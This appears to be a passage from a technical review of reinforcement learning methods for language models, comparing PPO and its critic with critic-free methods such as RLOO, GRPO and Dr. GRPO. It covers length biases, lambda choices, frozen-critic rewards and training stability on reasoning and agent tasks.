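| Method | Baseline for the correct response | Baseline for each wrong response | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 |
| GRPO | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

The GRPO values use a standard deviation of 0.433. Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, get 1.5 and −0.5.

Every token in a response gets the same weight, which is positive if the response is correct and negative if it is wrong. Slips that the policy later corrected can therefore get positive weight, and good opening steps can get negative weight.

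If all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the policy gradient. This happens often with very easy or very hard prompts. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets every response right in about 66% of groups of eight. These groups don't bias RLOO's gradient, but generating them takes as long as generating useful ones.

### How much a group can replace

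For a given prompt, let the rewards of independent responses have variance $\sigma^2$. A baseline that knew the policy's exact average reward on that prompt would leave advantages with variance $\sigma^2$. RLOO has to estimate the average from $k-1$ responses, which adds some noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A_i) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k-1} = \frac{k}{k-1}\,\sigma^2$$

The variance is twice the ideal with two responses, 1.33 times with four and 1.07 times with 16. A critic that predicted only the difficulty of each prompt would therefore reduce the variance by almost nothing in a large group. To be worth training, it has to track how the chance of success changes during a response. RLOO assigns credit much like the flat critic in the earlier four-token example at λ = 1, so a trained critic whose predictions are also nearly flat would improve on it very little.

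### GRPO's scaling and length biases

GRPO's standard loss averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, which divides each token's weight by the length of its response. If two wrong answers have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 in a 100-token answer but only −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this favours long wrong answers over short ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones.

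Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias, which depends on the prompt's difficulty. If one response in eight is correct, its reward is 0.875 above the group's mean, and GRPO scales this up to 2.65. If four are correct, each is 0.5 above the mean, which becomes only 1. Averaged over all eight responses, the absolute advantage is still largest for the evenly balanced prompt, but the scaling raises the harder prompt's average from 44% of the balanced prompt's to 66%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the scaling as giving very easy and very hard prompts larger advantages than balanced ones, which is true only for responses with the rarer outcome.

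Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. It uses $R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)$ as the advantage and divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum response length. In the example above, the advantages become 0.75 and −0.25. Multiplying them by 4/3 gives RLOO's 1 and −1/3. In general, RLOO's advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by $G/(G-1)$, a difference that adjusting the learning rate can offset.

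To test the correction, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Some of the growth in length that researchers had interpreted as a model learning to reflect may therefore have come from the loss formula.

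Two other studies support parts of this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method that also spreads credit evenly over tokens. The version trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than the version trained only on correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO was unstable on a model whose responses to the same prompt varied widely in length, and stable on one whose response lengths varied less.

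PPO implementations can have the length bias too. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source ones, and all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

### The argument that RLHF does not need PPO

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that PPO's main components address noisy gradients, a problem that RLHF hardly has. PPO was designed for policies that start from random parameters, whose gradients are so noisy that it is worth accepting some bias to reduce the noise. A language model, however, starts RLHF after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. In the paper's fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most likely token had a probability of about 60% at most positions, and the top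 16 tokens together had more than 90%.

Whole responses can still differ. If the most likely token has a 60% chance at every position, the chance of drawing it 20 times in a row is about 1 in 27,000. The noise in the gradient depends on how much rewards vary across responses, so the experiments are better evidence of that noise than the token probabilities are.

In the first experiment, the researchers ran PPO on dialogue data from Anthropic, with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower setting. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Turning it off, and then also removing the probability ratio, did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly. They took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little opportunity to drift.

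Next, they tested whether a baseline for each token was useful. What they call vanilla policy gradient is PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping or ratio, so it still learns a baseline for each partial response. Their REINFORCE version treats the whole response as one action and uses a running average of all rewards as its baseline. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with reference responses from the datasets, giving these win rates:

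| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (%) | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B (%) | Dialogue, Llama 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The paper reports that vanilla policy gradient led PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%, but the smallest lead based on the win rates in the table is 2.8 points. RLOO with four responses led PPO by 10 to 32 points. REINFORCE did at least as well as vanilla policy gradient in all three columns, so learning a baseline for each token brought no visible benefit.

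The largest gaps may reflect a PPO run that went wrong. PPO's dialogue responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. The PPO model answered a question about why stretching too hard hurts with one short sentence, which a judge of helpfulness was unlikely to prefer. Ahmadian and colleagues also do not state which λ produced PPO's win rates. If λ was below 1, part of vanilla policy gradient's lead repeats the result of the λ experiment.

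The researchers also added random noise to the rewards. RLOO's reward fell much less than RAFT's, a method that fine-tunes the model on the best response in each group. The test did not include PPO, so it does not show that removing the critic makes training more robust to noise. The study also did not cover overoptimisation, human ratings or rewards within a response. It makes a good case that a critic adds little when responses are short and a reward model gives each one a single score, but it does not test reasoning over thousands of tokens.

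### VAPO's case for a critic

*VAPO*, from ByteDance, argues that critic-based methods can ultimately outperform critic-free methods on long reasoning if the critic can be trained well. A critic can give different amounts of credit to different tokens, which matters when one subtle error ruins a long solution. It can also apply what it has learned to new prompts, whereas the average reward of a group of responses is useful only for the prompt they answer.

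They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and reached 60.4% on AIME 2024. The critic-free DAPO recipe had scored 50% with the same base model, and DeepSeek's GRPO run had scored 47%. VAPO needed 60% as many steps to reach DAPO's score, and its three runs all peaked between 60% and 61% without crashing. The researchers then removed each of its seven changes to PPO in turn:

| Change removed | Concerns the critic or its use? | AIME 2024 (%) |
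|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60 |
| Training the critic before the policy | Yes | 11 |
| Separate λ for the critic, set to 1 | Yes | 33 |
| λ adjusted to response length | Yes | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | No | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | No | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | No | 54 |
| Sampling each prompt 16 times | No | 55 |
| All seven (ordinary PPO) | – | 5 |

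The three changes related to the critic had the largest effects. This shows that a poorly prepared critic does great damage, but it doesn't show that a good critic is better than none. A fairer test would replace VAPO's critic with a group average and keep everything else the same.

The closest available comparison for VAPO is DAPO, which also raises the upper clipping limit, weights tokens equally and samples groups. DAPO lacks VAPO's extra imitation of correct responses, and without it VAPO scored 54%, 4 points above DAPO. That gap is a rough estimate of the critic's contribution, because the DAPO score came from an earlier report and the recipes differ in other ways. VinePPO, VC-PPO and GenAC also outscored GRPO on mathematics, so the direction of the result is fairly consistent, although GenAC's lead was under 2 points.

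### A frozen critic as the reward

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li and colleagues tested whether a critic could predict success well enough to replace the reward. They first ran ordinary PPO for 800 steps on mathematics problems, using about 563,000 responses marked by a rule-based checker. They then took the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, froze the critic, and continued training the policy. The critic's prediction at the last token replaced the checker's mark as the reward, and its earlier predictions served as the baseline.

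The critic gave longer responses lower scores than shorter ones to the same problem with the same outcome, and the policy could exploit this bias. In an early run that used the raw score as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell sharply. The researchers therefore subtracted a correction for length and converted the result to 1 or 0 with a fixed threshold. They fitted the correction and the threshold on 512 checked responses, where the resulting reward agreed with the checker 93.4% of the time.

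They also tried using the length-corrected score directly, without the threshold:

| Training | Four-test average after 300 steps (%) | AIME 2026, best (%) | AIME 2026, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| PPO with the checker | 41.8 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| Frozen critic, reward of 1 or 0 | 41.1 | 25.7 | 21.2 |
| Frozen critic, corrected score | – | 29.2 | 16.2 |

The AIME figures in the third row are averages over three runs. With the threshold, the frozen critic roughly matched ordinary PPO. But PPO improved the four-test average by only 1.8 points, so there was little improvement to match.

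Without the threshold, accuracy peaked at 29.2% at step 110 and then fell below its starting level. By the end, responses were 34% longer and nearly all reached the token limit. The average response stated its answer 68 times, up from 1.8. This resembles the overoptimisation of a reward model. The researchers tried four strengths of length correction, and three of the runs finished below the starting policy. The peak is also uncertain because the test has 30 problems with eight attempts each, so the lead over PPO's best result is ten correct answers out of 240.

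Freezing the critic reduced the compute needed for 300 steps from 388 to 281 GPU-hours, but the original PPO run that trained the critic had taken about 900 GPU-hours. The frozen critic could also score unfinished responses. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half the responses never finished, yet accuracy during training averaged 47.6%, compared with 46.6% for PPO under the same limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% finished, the critic's scores became unreliable and accuracy fell by 10 points.

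### What the frozen critic knew

The same study measured how early the critic could tell successful responses from failed ones. The table gives the probability that it scored a successful response above a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Tokens read | Responses to any problem | Responses to the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
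| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, the critic predicted problem difficulty well but could barely predict which attempts would succeed. Over the first 2,048 tokens, at least 95% of the variation in its scores came from differences between problems, which a group average also captures. The critic added information beyond that average mainly in the later part of a response. Part of this delay is unavoidable, since even a perfect critic can't predict the outcome of choices the policy has not yet made.

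### Was the critic to blame for instability?

Li and colleagues attribute PPO's instability on long reasoning to the way trainers update the policy, not to the critic. They reviewed 74 of their own runs that had lasted at least 60 steps, and counted a run as failed if the policy's entropy fell below 35% of its starting value or rose above 180%. Of the 29 runs that took several gradient steps per batch, 23 failed. Of the 45 that took one step, 8 failed, including none of the seven that used ordinary PPO with a checker. All 25 single-step runs with 1,024 responses per batch were stable.

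The runs also differed in their starting policy, response limit, clipping range and reward, so this was not a controlled experiment. The researchers checked some of these differences. The failures came from three different starting policies, and all eight multi-step runs with the usual clipping range failed. But the stable 1,024-response runs were also the ones that used the final reward. "Stable" refers only to entropy, so the run that fell from 29.2% to 16.2% counts as stable.

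This record is consistent with the evidence that critics caused other failures. Yuan and colleagues traced their collapse to a critic copied from a reward model and trained with λ = 0.95. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by starting their critic from the supervised model with a new output layer, training it alone for 30 steps and using λ = 1. The symptoms also differed, since Yuan and colleagues saw shorter responses rather than runaway entropy.

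VAPO suggests that taking several steps per batch can work. It appears to have taken 16 steps on each batch of 8,192 responses, and none of its three runs crashed. Each step averaged over 512 responses, so the updates may still have had the low variance that Li and colleagues recommend.

### Why studies disagree about λ

Ahmadian and colleagues found λ = 1 best, while Yuan and colleagues got their best results between 0.95 and 0.99, with λ = 1 about 12 points worse. Their experiments differed in several ways at once:

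| Study | Task and reward | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Short dialogue, reward model | Trained during PPO | 1 beat 0.95, 0.5 and 0 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics | Trained during PPO | 1 beat 0.95 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Long mathematics, answer checker | Pretrained, with λ = 1 for its targets | 0.95 and 0.99 beat 1 |

With λ below 1, long responses benefit most from the lower noise but also suffer most from the fading of the final score. Length can't be the whole explanation, because λ = 1 has also worked on reasoning tasks. A survey of replications, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero trained stably with PPO at λ = 1, and that PPO at λ = 1 clearly outperformed GRPO in another project, Logic-RL.

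The type of reward may also matter. Yuan and colleagues gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1. If the policy succeeds half the time, every reward is one point from the average, which makes whole-response advantages noisy and variance reduction more valuable. A reward model's scores may differ less between similar replies. But λ = 1 did better in DeepSeek's comparison, which also used mathematics, so this explanation is incomplete too.

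Critic preparation is the explanation that best fits the results. A lower λ makes the policy rely more on the critic. This helped Yuan and colleagues once they had prepared their critic carefully, but their PPO run with an ordinary critic and λ = 0.95 failed. In Qi, Zhou and Lee's experiments, described earlier, lowering λ to 0.99 likewise destabilised training with a standard critic but not with an improved one.

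On this reading, λ = 1 is safer with an untested critic, and a slightly lower value can help once the critic is accurate. This remains an inference, because none of these studies varied length, reward type and critic preparation separately. However, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found PPO stable with λ below 1 and unstable at λ = 1. Its training sets contained only four to eight problems, so the result may not apply to ordinary runs.

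### What published training reports use

Most published reports on large reasoning models in 2025 describe training without a critic. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 as examples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* adds two smaller projects that used GRPO, Light-R1 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. However, ByteDance kept a critic for both Seed1.5-Thinking and VAPO, and Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL used PPO.

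It is less clear which approach prevailed in 2026. In September 2026, Li and colleagues still called critic-free training the prevailing approach, but the systems they cited all dated from 2025. The recent work in favour of critics, including SP³O, TPPO, GenAC and the frozen-critic study, reports research experiments, not the training of released systems. Companies that don't publish their methods may train their models differently.

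*DeepSeek-R1* gives practical reasons for dropping the critic. With λ = 1, PPO came close to GRPO on the MATH problems, but finding that setting took extra tuning, and the critic needed extra memory and computation. The report also argues that values are hard to predict in long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. An accurate value averages over such revisions, so a critic is still possible in principle, but the revisions make partial responses less informative. This is consistent with how little the frozen critic could predict about individual attempts early on.

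### What long agent tasks change

An agent that searches the web or edits software may take many actions before it receives a score. Generating these episodes can take most of the training time, and a critic-free method needs several complete episodes of each task before it can compute an advantage. PPO can learn from a single episode, so it does not have to wait for the slowest episode in a group.

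Hard tasks also produce more groups in which every attempt fails, leaving nothing to compare. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes. A good critic could still identify which failed attempts made progress and where they went wrong. But it would have to learn this from very few successes, so it is hardest to train on the tasks where it would help most.

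Monte Carlo estimates are also harder to obtain for agent tasks, because resuming a task partway through may require restoring files, web pages or another person's replies.

Direct comparisons on agent tasks favour PPO more for its stability than for its final performance. *Search-R1* (2025) trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO learned faster because PPO's critic needed time to become useful, but GRPO's reward later collapsed while PPO's stayed steady. Their final performance was similar. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) also found that GRPO often collapsed and PPO did not. PPO did better on questions that needed one piece of information, and GRPO did better on questions that required combining several.

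REINFORCE, which has no critic, was also stable in the second study, so GRPO's collapses may come from its group scaling or loss formula rather than from the absence of a critic. PPO did worse on the multi-step questions, where credit assignment should matter more. Li and colleagues argue that a critic's early forecasts would be most useful for long agent tasks, but they tested their critic only on mathematics.
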